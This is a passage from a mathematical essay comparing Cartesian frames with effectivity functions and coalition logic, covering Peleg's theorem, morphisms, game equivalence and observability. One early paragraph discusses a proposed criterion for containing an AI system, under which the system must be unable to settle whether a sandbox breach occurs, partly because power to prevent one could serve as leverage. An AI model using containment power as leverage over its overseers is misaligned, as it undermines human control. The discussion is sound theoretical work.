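| Regularity | Sets in Ensure(C_K) and Ensure(C_K\*) always overlap | The cell where a row and a column cross |
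| Tightness | For every K and S, S ∈ Ensure(C_K) or W∖S ∈ Ensure(C_K\*) | For every S, a row inside S or a column outside it |

*Beyond Ability* sorts a coalition's power over a yes-or-no question into four kinds. A coalition with full control can guarantee either answer, which is Garrabrant's controllability. A coalition with positive determination can guarantee only yes, like a monitor who can trigger an emergency shutdown but can't stop other monitors from triggering one. A coalition with adverse determination can guarantee only no, like a member of a board that needs unanimous consent, who can block a motion but can't pass it alone. A coalition with full inability can guarantee neither answer.

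The paper suggests that containing an AI system may require full inability over whether a breach occurs, because a system that could guarantee no breach might use that power as leverage. This criterion seems too strict. If a sandbox is so secure that the table contains no breaches, every row excludes a breach, so the system counts as able to prevent one and the sandbox fails the test. A sandbox can pass only if, whatever the system does, something else could still cause a breach.

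For person 2, the 16 subsets of W divide up like this:

| Kind of power | Can ensure | Can prevent | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | yes | yes | {ww, bw}, {wb, bb} |
| Positive determination | yes | no | The four sets of three outcomes, and W |
| Adverse determination | no | yes | The four sets of one outcome, and ∅ |
| Full inability | no | no | {ww, wb}, {bw, bb}, {ww, bb}, {wb, bw} |

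The first two sets in the bottom row are the ones person 1 controls, since they concern the colour of his own shirt. By regularity, if one side has full control over a question, the other side has full inability, meaning it can't settle the question either way. *Beyond Ability* proves that the converse also holds under alpha-duality, so in a tight form, if one side can't settle a question either way, the other side controls it. The shirt form is not tight, and neither person controls whether the shirts match.

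## Which patterns of power are possible?

No procedure could let person 2 force the shirts to match and also let person 1 force them to differ. A list of powers like that is impossible, however cleverly somebody designs the rules. Peleg proved that two properties are enough to separate the possible lists from the impossible ones. Take an effectivity function Eff that satisfies his four basic conditions. It is the alpha-effectivity function of some game form if and only if

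- it is closed under supersets: if S is in Eff(K) and T contains S, then T is in Eff(K);
- it is superadditive: if K and L are disjoint coalitions, S is in Eff(K) and T is in Eff(L), then S ∩ T is in Eff(K ∪ L).

For finitely many outcomes Peleg refers to a proof that Moulin published in 1983. His own proof also covers infinite sets of outcomes.

Every game form has both properties. Closure under supersets is immediate. Superadditivity holds because disjoint coalitions K and L can play their strategies for S and T at the same time, and the outcome then lies in both sets. The converse is the surprising half of the theorem, that every list with these two properties comes from some game form.

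### What superadditivity rules out

The beta powers in the shirt example include a match for person 2 and a mismatch for person 1. *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms* (2017), a survey of the field, points out that these powers are not superadditive. Therefore, no game form has them as its alpha powers.

The survey also describes committees, in which a winning coalition can force any outcome and every other coalition can force only W. If there are at least two outcomes, superadditivity requires that no two disjoint coalitions both be winning, since they could then force different outcomes. It also requires that a winning coalition still win when it gains members. Any committee that meets these two requirements has a voting procedure that gives its coalitions exactly these powers.

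Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, considered procedures in which, whenever all the players together can force something, some single player can force it alone. Pauly found that every such procedure is a dictatorship. If player 1 could force x and player 2 could force a different outcome y, superadditivity would let them force the empty set together, which is impossible. So the same player must be able to force every outcome.

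Legal rights do not always fit the theorem. Superadditivity implies that a coalition never loses power by gaining members, because newcomers can always force W, and S ∩ W = S. Peleg's counterexample is a taxi driver who has the right to smoke when he is alone in his car but whose passengers can stop him. Peleg calls such conflicts marginal and assumes they do not occur. Since the driver's right depends on who is present, one can also argue that there are two game forms, one for the driver alone and one for the driver with passengers, and that superadditivity holds within each.

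### The version for frames

With two players, Peleg's conditions already settle what the empty coalition and the pair can force. Superadditivity then restricts only how the powers of the two individuals fit together, which we can state in terms of a frame and its dual. Let F and G be non-empty families of subsets of W, each closed under supersets. Then:

There is a frame C with Ensure(C) = F and Ensure(C\*) = G if and only if S ∩ T ≠ ∅ for every S in F and every T in G.

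The condition is necessary by regularity. To show that it is sufficient, we can build the frame. Each option of the agent is a triple (S, p, i), where S is a set from F, p is a rule that picks one member from each non-empty subset of W, and i is a bit, 0 or 1. (If W is infinite, the existence of such rules may depend on the axiom of choice.) Each option of the environment is a triple (T, q, j) of the same kind, with T from G. The outcome is

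- p(S ∩ T) if i = j;
- q(S ∩ T) if i ≠ j.

So the agent's rule picks from the overlap of S and T if the bits agree, and the environment's rule picks from it if they differ. The overlap is never empty, so there is always something to pick.

We now need to check that the row (S, p, i) contains all the outcomes in S and no others:

1. Every entry in the row belongs to S ∩ T for some T, so it belongs to S.
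2. Let s be any member of S. The environment can name W, which is in G because G is non-empty and closed under supersets. It can also choose the bit that differs from i and a rule q with q(S) = s. The entry is then q(S ∩ W) = q(S) = s.

The agent can therefore ensure a set exactly when the set contains some member of F. Since F is closed under supersets, these sets are exactly the members of F. The argument for columns is the same, except that the agent names W, matches the environment's bit, and uses a rule that picks the desired member of T.

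The two bits form a game of matching pennies, so neither side can guarantee that its own rule picks the outcome. This stops the agent from gaining extra power. Suppose F and G both contain only W, so that neither side should be able to force anything more specific. If the agent's rule always picked the outcome, she could force any x in W by choosing a rule that picks x from W, which would make her a dictator.

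The theorem also shows how much the distribution of power can vary. If person 1 keeps his seven ensurable sets from the shirt example, person 2's ensurable sets can form any non-empty family that is closed under supersets and whose members each intersect all of his sets. The largest such family consists of her nine beta-effective sets, which she can force if she chooses her shirt after seeing his. Peleg gives this sequential procedure as an example of a game form that fails to represent the original constitution, because it lets person 2 force a match.

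### A board with two members

Both members of a two-person board must agree to pass a motion. The outcomes are "no" and "yes". Either member can force "no" but neither can force "yes", so F and G both consist of {no} and {no, yes}. These sets all contain "no", so they overlap and the construction applies.

There are only two rules, since the only real choice is which outcome to pick from {no, yes}. Each member therefore has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 options: a set, a rule and a bit. If a member names {no}, the outcome is "no" whatever the rules and bits, so four of the eight options are duplicates of each other. Merging them leaves five:

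| | {no} | W, picks no, 0 | W, picks yes, 0 | W, picks no, 1 | W, picks yes, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {no} | no | no | no | no | no |
| W, picks no, 0 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| W, picks yes, 0 | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| W, picks no, 1 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| W, picks yes, 1 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The first row and the first column contain only "no", and every other row and column contains both outcomes, so each member can force "no" but not "yes", as required. An ordinary ballot gives the members the same powers with two options each.

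For larger examples, the construction gives people far more options than necessary. The shirt example has four outcomes, which allow 20,736 rules. With seven sets and two bits, each person would have 290,304 options, although two shirts each are enough. Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2009), in *On effectivity functions of game forms*, describe Moulin's and Peleg's proofs as constructive. But those constructions may need a number of strategies doubly exponential in the size of the effectivity function, whereas Boros and colleagues' construction needs only a linear number.

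### Peleg's proof and more than two players

Peleg's own construction uses similar ingredients but works for any number of players. Each player names a coalition that includes him and a set which that coalition can force. He also chooses a whole number and a rule for picking outcomes. A coalition has agreed on a set if all its members name that coalition and that set. Each player names only one coalition, so coalitions that have agreed never share a member, and by superadditivity their sets have at least one outcome in common. The sum of the players' numbers, modulo n, determines whose rule picks the outcome from those common to all the agreed sets. If no coalition has agreed on a set, the rule picks from all of W.

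With two players, the bits replace the whole numbers, and neither player has to name a coalition. The two players can together force any outcome x by each naming W and choosing a rule that picks x from W.

With three or more players, checking each coalition's frame separately isn't enough. Suppose a bystander, person 3, joins the two shirt-wearers and has no influence on the outcome. Persons 1 and 2 keep their individual powers, with or without the bystander's help. Now suppose we specify that persons 1 and 2 together can force only what one of them could already force alone, while all three together can force anything. Then, for every coalition, each set it can force overlaps each set the others can force, so each coalition has a suitable frame. But no game form produces all these frames at once, because persons 1 and 2 could force {ww} by both wearing white. This list of powers therefore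 satisfies the condition on frames and their duals but violates superadditivity.

### Coalition logic and an error about infinity

Logicians took up the representation theorem because it lets them replace strategies with effectivity functions. In Pauly's coalition logic, the formula [K]φ means that coalition K can force φ to be true. Each state in a model has its own effectivity function, whose outcomes are also states. Pauly could therefore study processes with many steps, such as votes in several rounds, and distinguish what a coalition can force in one step from what it can eventually bring about. Superadditivity becomes the axiom that if K and L are disjoint, then [K]φ and [L]ψ together imply [K ∪ L](φ ∧ ψ).

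Pauly wanted a representation theorem for game forms that need not reach every outcome in W, such as the shirt example with the unavailable green shirts added. So he replaced Peleg's conditions on the empty coalition and the coalition of all players with N-maximality, the condition that if the empty coalition cannot force S, then all the players together can force W∖S. He called an effectivity function playable if it is N-maximal, superadditive and closed under supersets, and if it lets every coalition force W and no coalition force the empty set. He claimed that the playable functions are exactly those that come from game forms.

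Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini (2013), in *Strategic games and truly playable effectivity functions*, showed that this is false for some infinite sets of outcomes. Their counterexample has a single player, a, and the natural numbers as outcomes:

- Eff({a}) consists of all infinite sets of numbers;
- Eff(∅) consists of all cofinite sets, which leave out only finitely many numbers.

This function is playable. It is superadditive because an infinite set is still infinite after losing finitely many members, and the intersection of two cofinite sets is cofinite. It is N-maximal because the complement of any set that is not cofinite is infinite. But no game form has these powers. In a game form with one player, each strategy leads to a single number n, so the player can force {n}, which is finite.

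Goranko and colleagues prove this by considering the empty coalition. In any game form, the smallest set that the empty coalition can force is the set Z of outcomes that g reaches. The cofinite sets have no smallest member, because we can always remove one more number. The missing condition is therefore that Eff(∅) must have a smallest member Z. Equivalently, whenever all the players together can force a set S, they can also force {x} for some x in S. Goranko and colleagues call playable functions that meet this condition truly playable, and prove that these are exactly the functions that come from game forms.

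When W is finite, every playable function is truly playable. The empty coalition is disjoint from itself, so by superadditivity it can force the overlap of any two sets that it can force. Since W has only finitely many subsets, repeating this step yields the smallest set that the empty coalition can force. The error did not affect Peleg's theorem even for infinite W, because his first condition makes W the only set that the empty coalition can force.

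Pauly's proof, which uses a construction much like Peleg's, fails because no player's choice can enforce the empty coalition's powers. In the counterexample, the empty coalition should be able to exclude the number 1, but player a can name the whole set of numbers and use a rule that picks 1 from it. The proof for finite sets has the same flaw, although the claim is true for them. For instance, if W includes the green shirts, both people can name W and use a rule that picks green. Goranko and colleagues fixed the proof by allowing rules to pick only outcomes that all the players together can force exactly.

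A Cartesian frame can have the two families in the counterexample. Every infinite set meets every cofinite set, so by the theorem for frames, some frame has an agent that can ensure exactly the infinite sets and an environment that can ensure exactly the cofinite ones. This is possible because the environment may have many options, while the empty coalition always has just one. Goranko and colleagues similarly add a player to handle every playable function that is not truly playable. This player, the "decider", settles what the others leave open, and every non-empty coalition of the original players keeps its powers.

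The correction left the axioms of coalition logic unchanged, because any formula that is true somewhere in a playable model is also true somewhere in a finite one, where the two conditions coincide. To express the difference, Goranko and colleagues had to add an operator to the language. Applied to φ, it is true when φ holds at some outcome that all the players together can force exactly.

### Coalition logics without superadditivity

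Some recent logics drop superadditivity. In *A minimal coalition logic*, Li and Ju (2024) give the example of two people in a room with one chair. Each can force an outcome in which he or she is seated, but together they can't force one in which both are. In a table of their actions, the cell for "both sit" would be empty. A Cartesian frame must have an outcome in every cell, so it can describe the situation only if the options are attempts to sit rather than sitting itself. Li and Ju reject this as a general solution because people can attempt anything at any time, which would make the notion of an available action trivial.

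Li and Ju drop three assumptions of Pauly's logic:

| Assumption | Meaning | Their example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of agents | Disjoint coalitions can always combine their available actions | Two people and one chair |
| Seriality | Every coalition always has an available action | A game of rock-paper-scissors that is already over |
| Determinism | The actions of all the agents together fix a single outcome | Two players throw dice and the higher number wins |

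In Li and Ju's models, a coalition's action is available if it is compatible with at least one combination of actions by the others, whereas in Pauly's it must be compatible with all of them. Without superadditivity, larger coalitions are not guaranteed to have at least as much power as smaller ones, so Li and Ju add this guarantee as a separate axiom. Their logic keeps closure under supersets and the principle that no coalition can force the impossible.

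Cartesian frames allow seriality to fail, because an agent may have no options. They can also represent indeterminism by giving the environment several columns. Li and Ju have doubts about treating nature as another agent in this way. If two people throw a vase out of a window and it breaks, Li and Ju find it strange to suppose that nature also did something to break it. This objection has less force against frames, where a column can simply be a function from the agent's options to outcomes.

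Since each of the three assumptions can hold or fail separately, there are eight possible logics, from Li and Ju's minimal one to Pauly's. In *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (2024), Li and Ju use a single method to prove completeness for the logics that keep some of the assumptions, which means that every formula true in all the relevant models follows from the axioms. *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics* (2025) covers all eight and lists earlier work in several branches of logic that had already dropped independence or determinism.

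## What does an effectivity function leave out?

An effectivity function leaves out whether two of an agent's options would lead to different outcomes given the same choice by the environment. This is because we compute it by noting which outcomes each row of the table contains, ignoring the columns in which they occur. To see the effect of this omission, we need to compare whole tables, which we can do using morphisms, the arrows between frames.

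### Morphisms carry power forward

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be two frames over W. A morphism from C to D consists of two functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f for every a in A and every f in F.

The function g maps each option of C's agent to an option of D's agent, and h maps each option of D's environment to an option of C's environment. Under the equation, the outcome must be the same when D's agent plays g(a) against f as when C's agent plays a against h(f). D's agent can therefore stand in for C's agent whatever D's environment does.

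Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with their driver, whose options were the seaside road (1, 5, 7) and the highway (5, 5, 5). She then discovers a country road that is equally pleasant in any weather, which adds the row (6, 6, 6). Sending each old road and each kind of weather to itself gives a morphism from the smaller frame to the larger one. There is no morphism back, because the new row would have to map to a row containing 6, and the smaller table has no 6.

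The discovery also changes what each side can force. The driver can now ensure {6}. The weather, on the other hand, has lost a power. A cloudy day used to guarantee the outcome 5, since both roads gave 5 under cloud, but the cloudy column now contains a 6 as well. This is an instance of a general rule. If there is a morphism from C to D, then

- Ensure(C) ⊆ Ensure(D), so D's agent can ensure everything that C's agent can;
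- Ensure(D\*) ⊆ Ensure(C\*), so C's environment can ensure everything that D's environment can.

Both parts follow from the defining equation:

1. Suppose row a of C lies inside S. For every f, the entry g(a)⋆f equals a·h(f), which is in row a and so in S. Row g(a) of D therefore lies inside S.
2. Suppose column f of D lies inside T. For every a, the entry a·h(f) equals g(a)⋆f, which is in column f and so in T. Column h(f) of C therefore lies inside T.

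Applying the rule to complements shows that D's agent can also prevent, and hence control, everything that C's agent can. Beta-effectivity carries over too, since D's environment can prevent no more than C's. The map from frames to powers therefore turns each morphism into an inclusion. Vannucci wanted something similar for game forms, but his morphisms, as printed, do not provide it.

The same reasoning extends from powers to any statement built from claims of the form "a·e lies in S" using "and", "or", "the agent has an option a such that" and "for every option e of the environment". If such a statement is true of C and there is a morphism from C to D, it is also true of D, because g supplies the agent's options and h translates the environment's. In *Information Transfer across Chu Spaces*, the logician Johan van Benthem worked out exactly what information passes along these morphisms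 when the table has only two possible entries. *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms* (2024) takes up his "flow formulas", the statements covered by his preservation theorem, and examines what is preserved by narrower classes of morphisms.

### Equal powers without a morphism

The converse of the rule would be that a morphism exists whenever the powers are related in this way. It fails, even when the powers on both sides are identical. For a counterexample, we return to the shirt table whose only outcomes are "same" and "different", now written x and y:

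| | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | x | y |
| a₂ | y | x |

The second table has three options on each side:

| | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | x | x | y |
| b₂ | y | x | x |
| b₃ | x | y | x |

Every row and every column of both tables contains both outcomes. Neither side of either table can force anything except {x, y}, so the two effectivity functions are the same. Neither table has duplicate rows or columns. Yet no morphism runs in either direction:

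1. Suppose (g, h) is a morphism from the small table to the large one. In every column of the small table, a₁ and a₂ give different outcomes. By the defining equation, g(a₁) and g(a₂) must then give different outcomes in all three columns of the large table, so one row has a y wherever the other has an x. But each row of the large table has two x's and one y, so any two of its rows both have an x in at least one column.
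2. Suppose (g, h) is a morphism from the large table to the small one. In every row of the small table, e₁ and e₂ give different outcomes, so h(e₁) and h(e₂) must give different outcomes in all three rows of the large table. Each column of the large table also has two x's and one y, so this is impossible for the same reason.

A guessing game illustrates the difference. One person hides a coin under one of several cups, and another looks under a single cup. If y means that she finds the coin, the game with three cups is the large table, up to the order of the rows, and the game with two cups is the small one. With two cups, the seeker has a pair of options of which exactly one finds the coin, wherever it is. She has no such pair with three cups, but she does have three options of which exactly two miss, wherever the coin is. The two-cup game has no such triple, even if options may be repeated.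 Both facts concern several rows at once, so an effectivity function can't represent either of them.

We can also state this using morphisms. For a set S of outcomes, let 1_S be the frame with a single row in which each member of S occurs once. A morphism from 1_S to C chooses a row of C and matches each entry in that row with the same outcome in S, so one exists exactly when C has a row whose entries all belong to S. The agent's part of an effectivity function is therefore a list of the one-row frames that have a morphism into C. To distinguish the two guessing games, we need a test frame with at least two rows, such as the small table.

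### Three standards of sameness

Two tables can count as the same by three useful standards, each looser than the one before. Which standard to use depends on what we want to know.

The strictest standard requires the tables to be the same, up to renaming, after we merge duplicate rows and duplicate columns. The merged table is called the frame's biextensional collapse, and frames with the same collapse are biextensionally equivalent. Garrabrant and colleagues treat equivalent frames as the same, because two acts that lead to the same outcome in every circumstance are a single act as far as the agent is concerned.

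Game theorists likewise merge duplicate strategies when they turn a normal form into a reduced normal form. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986) that the reduced normal form contains everything that matters for rational play. Their reduction also removes any strategy whose payoffs match those of a random mixture of other strategies. A frame has no payoffs or probabilities, so only exact duplicates can merge. Pauly observes that game forms with the same reduced form always have the same alpha-effectivity function, but that game forms with the same alpha-effectivity function can have different reduced forms.

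An intermediate standard compares the exact ranges of the rows and columns, where the range of a row or column is the set of outcomes that occur in it. Van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist (2017), in *A New Game Equivalence and its Modal Logic*, call these sets a player's basic powers, and call two games strongly power equivalent if each player has the same basic powers in both. The two guessing games meet this standard because every row and column in both has the range {x, y}.

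Power equivalence, the loosest standard, requires only that each side can force the same sets. These sets are the exact ranges and all their supersets. When W is finite, the powers determine only the smallest ranges. If one row's range strictly contains another's, we cannot tell from the effectivity function that the larger set is a range.

The shirts provide an example of such a loss. Suppose we merge ww and bw into one outcome p, so that we record person 1's colour only when person 2 wears blue. If they dress at the same time, the table is this:

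| | Person 1 wears white | Person 1 wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| Person 2 wears white | p | p |
| Person 2 wears blue | wb | bb |

If person 2 sees his shirt before she chooses, she has four plans:

| | Person 1 wears white | Person 1 wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| Always white | p | p |
| Copy | p | bb |
| Contrast | wb | p |
| Always blue | wb | bb |

Copying has the range {p, bb} and contrasting has the range {wb, p}. Both contain {p}, which person 2 can force by always wearing white, so neither adds to what she can force. Person 1's column ranges are {p, wb} and {p, bb} in both tables. The two procedures therefore distribute power identically, although person 2 observes something in only one of them.

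There is a morphism from the simultaneous table to the sequential one, which sends white to "always white" and blue to "always blue". There is no morphism in the other direction. If the column map h of such a morphism sent both of person 1's shirts to the same column, "always blue" would become a row of two wb's or two bb's. If h sent them to different columns, "copy" would become a row with one p and one bb. The simultaneous table contains none of these rows.

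Van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist (2018) use this pair of games, with different names for the outcomes, to motivate basic powers in *A New Game Equivalence, its Logic and Algebra*. In one game, player A either chooses p or lets player E choose between q and r. In the other, E first decides whether A will choose between p and q or between p and r. Each player has the same powers in both games. If we read A's choices as "and" and E's as "or", this mirrors the distributive law of logic, by which "p and (q or r)" is equivalent to "(p and q) or (p and r)". Van Benthem and colleagues still doubt that the games are the same, because only in the second can A limit the outcome to p or q and let E determine which.

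Pauly uses the same pair of games and gives a reason based on preferences. Suppose person 2 likes bb best, then p, then wb. Copying gives her the better of the two available outcomes whichever shirt person 1 wears. When they dress at the same time, neither of her options does that.

| What two frames must share | Name in game theory or logic | A pair that meets this standard but not the stricter one |
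|---|---|---|
| The whole table, after we merge duplicate rows and columns | Same reduced normal form | |
| The exact ranges of rows and of columns | Strong (or basic) power equivalence | Guessing with two cups and with three |
| The sets that each side can force | Power equivalence | Dressing at the same time and dressing second, with ww and bw merged |

Van Benthem and colleagues also define a standard that lies between merging duplicates and comparing ranges. It links cells in one table to cells in the other that have the same outcome. Whenever a player changes strategy in one table, that player must be able to reach a linked cell by changing strategy in the other. They call games that meet this standard strategic form equivalent, though despite its name, the standard does not preserve the whole table. In the guessing games, we can link every x in one table to every x in the other, and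 do the same for y. Each row and column contains both outcomes, so every change has a counterpart, and the two games are equivalent in this sense even though there is no morphism between them.

### Which exact ranges are possible?

The 2017 paper states, for two-player games, the same condition on forcible sets as the theorem for frames in the previous section. It then proves a counterpart for exact ranges. Let F and G now be any non-empty families of sets, not necessarily closed under supersets. Some table has exactly the sets in F as its row ranges and exactly the sets in G as its column ranges if and only if

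- every set in F overlaps every set in G;
- every outcome that belongs to a set in one family also belongs to a set in the other.

The second condition is necessary because every cell lies in both a row and a column. For example, if the only row range is {x}, then {x, y} can't be a column range, since y would have to occur in some row.

For sufficiency, van Benthem and colleagues make each of the column player's options a triple (T, u, j), where T is a set from G, u is an outcome and j is a bit. The row player's options are all the rules that pick a member of T for each triple and whose set of picks belongs to F. These picks are the entries of the table, so every row has a range in F and every column stays inside its T. The labels u and j only provide extra copies of each T, so that a rule can pick whichever member of T it needs in one column and still cover a whole set from F using the others.

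### When powers are enough

Social choice theorists have good reason to choose the loosest standard, because many game forms can represent one constitution. Peleg imagines a society of several communities, each of which chooses its own game form. One community might have people fill in forms while another has them meet and take turns. If we insisted on identical tables, each community would have a different constitution. Comparing effectivity functions instead tests whether people have the same powers in every community, as the constitution requires.

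Powers also work better than exact ranges when a procedure has several stages. Suppose only person 2's shirt matters, and she chooses it alone. Her exact ranges are {white} and {blue}. Now let person 1 first open or close a window, which doesn't itself affect the outcome. Person 2 can wear white if the window is open and blue if it is closed, which gives her a new exact range, {white, blue}. But the window stage by itself has the same exact ranges as no stage at all, because it always ends with her about to dress. Van Benthem and colleagues found that strong power equivalence fails in this way when games are played in sequence. They fix this by letting a strategy narrow a player's moves without settling on one, so person 2 could leave her colour undecided even without a window.

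Ordinary powers don't need this repair, provided everyone knows the result of one stage before the next begins. A player can force the final outcome into S exactly when she can force the first stage to end in a state from which she can force S. Replacing any stage with another that gives the same powers therefore leaves the powers over the final outcome unchanged. For example, person 2 can still force either colour after person 1 touches the window, as she could before.

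An effectivity function retains a little information about timing. Van Benthem and colleagues report that, with two players, a pattern of powers comes from some game of perfect information, in which people move one at a time and see every earlier move, exactly when it is both possible and tight. The original shirt table isn't tight, so no such game has its powers, as Pauly notes for a table of this form. After we merge ww and bw, person 2 can ensure five of the eight subsets of {p, wb, bb} and person 1 can ensure three, so the pattern is tight. Both of van Benthem's games produce this pattern, one with A moving first and the other with E. The effectivity function therefore shows that a game of perfect information can produce these powers, but not who would move first.

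Sometimes the powers in a game form also determine whether it has an equilibrium. Suppose again that person 2 wants the shirts to match and person 1 wants them to differ. Peleg proves that no game form with the powers of the original shirt example has a Nash equilibrium under these preferences, however many strategies it offers. If an equilibrium led to a match, person 1 could switch to a strategy that produced a mismatch, because person 2 can't force a match. If it led to a mismatch, person 2 could likewise produce a match, because person 1 can't force a mismatch. Peleg also cites results by Vladimir Gurvich and Joseph Abdou showing that, for two players, the effectivity function determines whether a game form has an equilibrium for every possible combination of rankings.

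These results concern players who choose their strategies without randomising. For matching pennies, Peleg suggests letting people randomise, and then powers are no longer enough. A seeker who picks a cup at random finds the coin half the time with two cups but a third of the time with three, even though the two games have identical effectivity functions.

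## Can either theory say what an agent knows when it chooses?

Neither theory contains beliefs, messages or memories. But an agent who learns something before choosing has more options, because it can make its choice depend on what it has learned. In a Cartesian frame, these options are extra rows in the table, so we can look for information there. An effectivity function reflects the information only if the extra options let the agent force a set of outcomes that it could not force before.

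### Observation as a supply of options

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defines observation in terms of these extra options. Let S be a set of outcomes, and let a₀ and a₁ be two of the agent's options. A conditional policy for them is an option a that copies a₀ when the outcome is in S and copies a₁ when it is not. Formally, for every e in E:

- if a·e ∈ S, then a·e = a₀·e;
- if a·e ∉ S, then a·e = a₁·e.

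The set S is observable if the agent has a conditional policy for every choice of a₀ and a₁. Obs(C) is the family of all observable sets.

When the two shirt-wearers dress at the same time, person 2 cannot observe whether person 1 wears white, which is the set {ww, wb}. If a₀ is "white" and a₁ is "blue", the policy of choosing a₀ when person 1 wears white and a₁ otherwise would be the row ww, bb, which is not in her table. She can observe only ∅ and W, for which the conditional policies are a₁ and a₀ respectively.

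If an agent can observe S and T, it can also observe the complement of S and the union of S and T. For the complement, we swap a₀ and a₁. For the union, we take an option a₂ that copies a₀ in S and a₁ elsewhere, then one that copies a₀ in T and a₂ elsewhere. The agent therefore observes everything that follows logically from its observations. Garrabrant contrasts this with the usual models of agents, which separate immediate sensory data from anything else the agent may know.

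### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

Person 2 cannot make her choice depend on the colour of her own shirt. To observe {ww, bw}, the set in which she wears white, she would need an option that copies "blue" if she wears white and "white" if she wears blue, and no option can do that. Garrabrant's proof generalises this contradiction, starting with a lemma about columns.

**Lemma.** If S is observable, every column of the table lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it.

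1. Suppose some column e has an entry a₀·e inside S and an entry a₁·e outside it.
2. Since S is observable, the agent has an option a that copies a₁ when the outcome is in S and a₀ when it is not.
3. If a·e is in S, it equals a₁·e, which is outside S. If a·e is outside S, it equals a₀·e, which is in S. Both cases are impossible.

**Theorem.** If the environment has at least one option, no set is both observable and controllable.

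If S is controllable, one row lies entirely inside S and another lies entirely outside it. Every column then has an entry in S and an entry outside it, so by the lemma S is not observable. The theorem requires the environment to have at least one option because otherwise an agent with options would vacuously control and observe every set. The theorem still holds for an agent with no options, since such an agent controls nothing.

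The same lemma shows that if an agent can both observe S and ensure S, then S was inevitable, meaning that it contains every outcome in the table. If the agent can ensure S, some row lies entirely in S, so every column has at least one entry in S. By the lemma, every column then lies entirely in S. Garrabrant regards the theorem as a hint of an arrow of time, since the facts an agent can observe would have to come before the facts it controls.

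The definition gives strange results at the extremes. In the shirt example, the empty coalition has no power, but it has only one row, so it vacuously has every conditional policy and "observes" all 16 subsets of W. The two people together have one column, so they control every set except ∅ and W, which are the only two sets they observe. Garrabrant acknowledges that this seems odd and replies that in a theory about choices, the closest thing to an input is whatever a choice can depend on.

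This reply is reasonable, but it means that observability is not knowledge. Suppose person 2 owns only a white shirt. She observes every set, even with her eyes shut, because she has nothing to decide. When she gets a blue shirt, she keeps her old option and gains another, but she now observes only ∅ and W. There is a morphism from the one-shirt table to the two-shirt table, so morphisms do not always carry observable sets forward, although they do carry ensurable ones.

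### Dressing second

Now let person 2 see person 1's shirt before she chooses. Peleg gives her one strategy for each function from person 1's colours to her own. She has four:

| | Person 1 wears white | Person 1 wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| Always white | ww | bw |
| Always blue | wb | bb |
| Copy | ww | bb |
| Contrast | wb | bw |

Garrabrant has the same table under other names. In his second umbrella example, the agent knows the weather before it decides whether to carry an umbrella:

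| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only if it rains | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | nr | us |

As before, we rename "umbrella" as person 2's white shirt and "rain" as person 1's white shirt. Carrying an umbrella only in the rain becomes copying, and carrying one only in the sun becomes contrasting. The umbrella table and the shirt table each have four observable sets. In the shirt table, with person 2 as the agent, these are ∅, W, {ww, wb} and {bw, bb}, so she observes person 1's colour. If we transpose the table to make person 1 the agent, only ∅ and W are observable. The table therefore contains evidence about who dressed first, even without labels.

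It doesn't settle what person 2's basic choice is. We could say that she chooses a colour and sometimes makes her colour depend on his. We could equally say that she chooses between matching and differing, in which case "always white" is the complicated policy. Garrabrant makes this point about the umbrella and leaves both readings open.

In this example, the effectivity function also changes. Person 2 can now ensure either a match or a mismatch, whereas before she was only beta-effective for each. She also controls four sets instead of two.

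The change in her powers follows a general rule. Take any frame C = (A, E, ·) in which both sides have options, and replace the agent's options by all functions f from E to A, where f played against e yields f(e)·e. Let us call the result the reply frame of C. Its agent can ensure S exactly when

there is an f such that f(e)·e ∈ S for every e in E.

Such an f exists if and only if the agent is beta-effective for S in C, meaning that for every e there is an a with a·e ∈ S. This is because f can choose a suitable a separately for each e, though doing so may require the axiom of choice when E is infinite. Seeing the environment's option before choosing therefore turns the agent's beta-powers into alpha-powers.

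The environment has the same powers in the reply frame as in C, because column e has the same range in both frames, namely the values a·e for a in A. The agent is beta-effective for S exactly when the environment cannot ensure W∖S, so in the reply frame, for every S, either the agent can ensure S or the environment can ensure W∖S. The reply frame is therefore tight, and full information adds to the agent's powers if and only if C was not already tight.

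This explains why the effectivity function didn't capture person 2's information after we merged ww and bw into p. That simultaneous table was already tight, so seeing person 1's shirt couldn't give her any new powers. But observability doesn't capture the information either. The outcome p occurs in both columns, so by the lemma any observable set that contains one column must contain the other, and only ∅ and W are observable. Observable sets are sets of outcomes, and these outcomes no longer always record person 1's colour. We need a different example to separate the two theories.

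### Information without new powers

Suppose person 1 may come to a party in white, come in blue, or stay at home. If he comes, the outcome records only whether the shirts match. If he stays away, it records only what person 2 wears. There are four outcomes:

- 1: the shirts match;
- 2: the shirts differ;
- 3: person 2 is alone in white;
- 4: person 2 is alone in blue.

If she has to dress without any information, the table is this:

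| | He comes in white | He comes in blue | He stays at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Now suppose that somebody tells her beforehand whether he is coming, but not what he will wear. She gains two plans:

| | He comes in white | He comes in blue | He stays at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| White if he comes, blue if not | 1 | 2 | 4 |
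| Blue if he comes, white if not | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In both tables, she can ensure only {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and W. His columns have the ranges {1, 2}, {1, 2} and {3, 4} in both, so he can ensure the same seven sets in each table. The effectivity functions are identical, and so are the exact ranges of the rows and columns.

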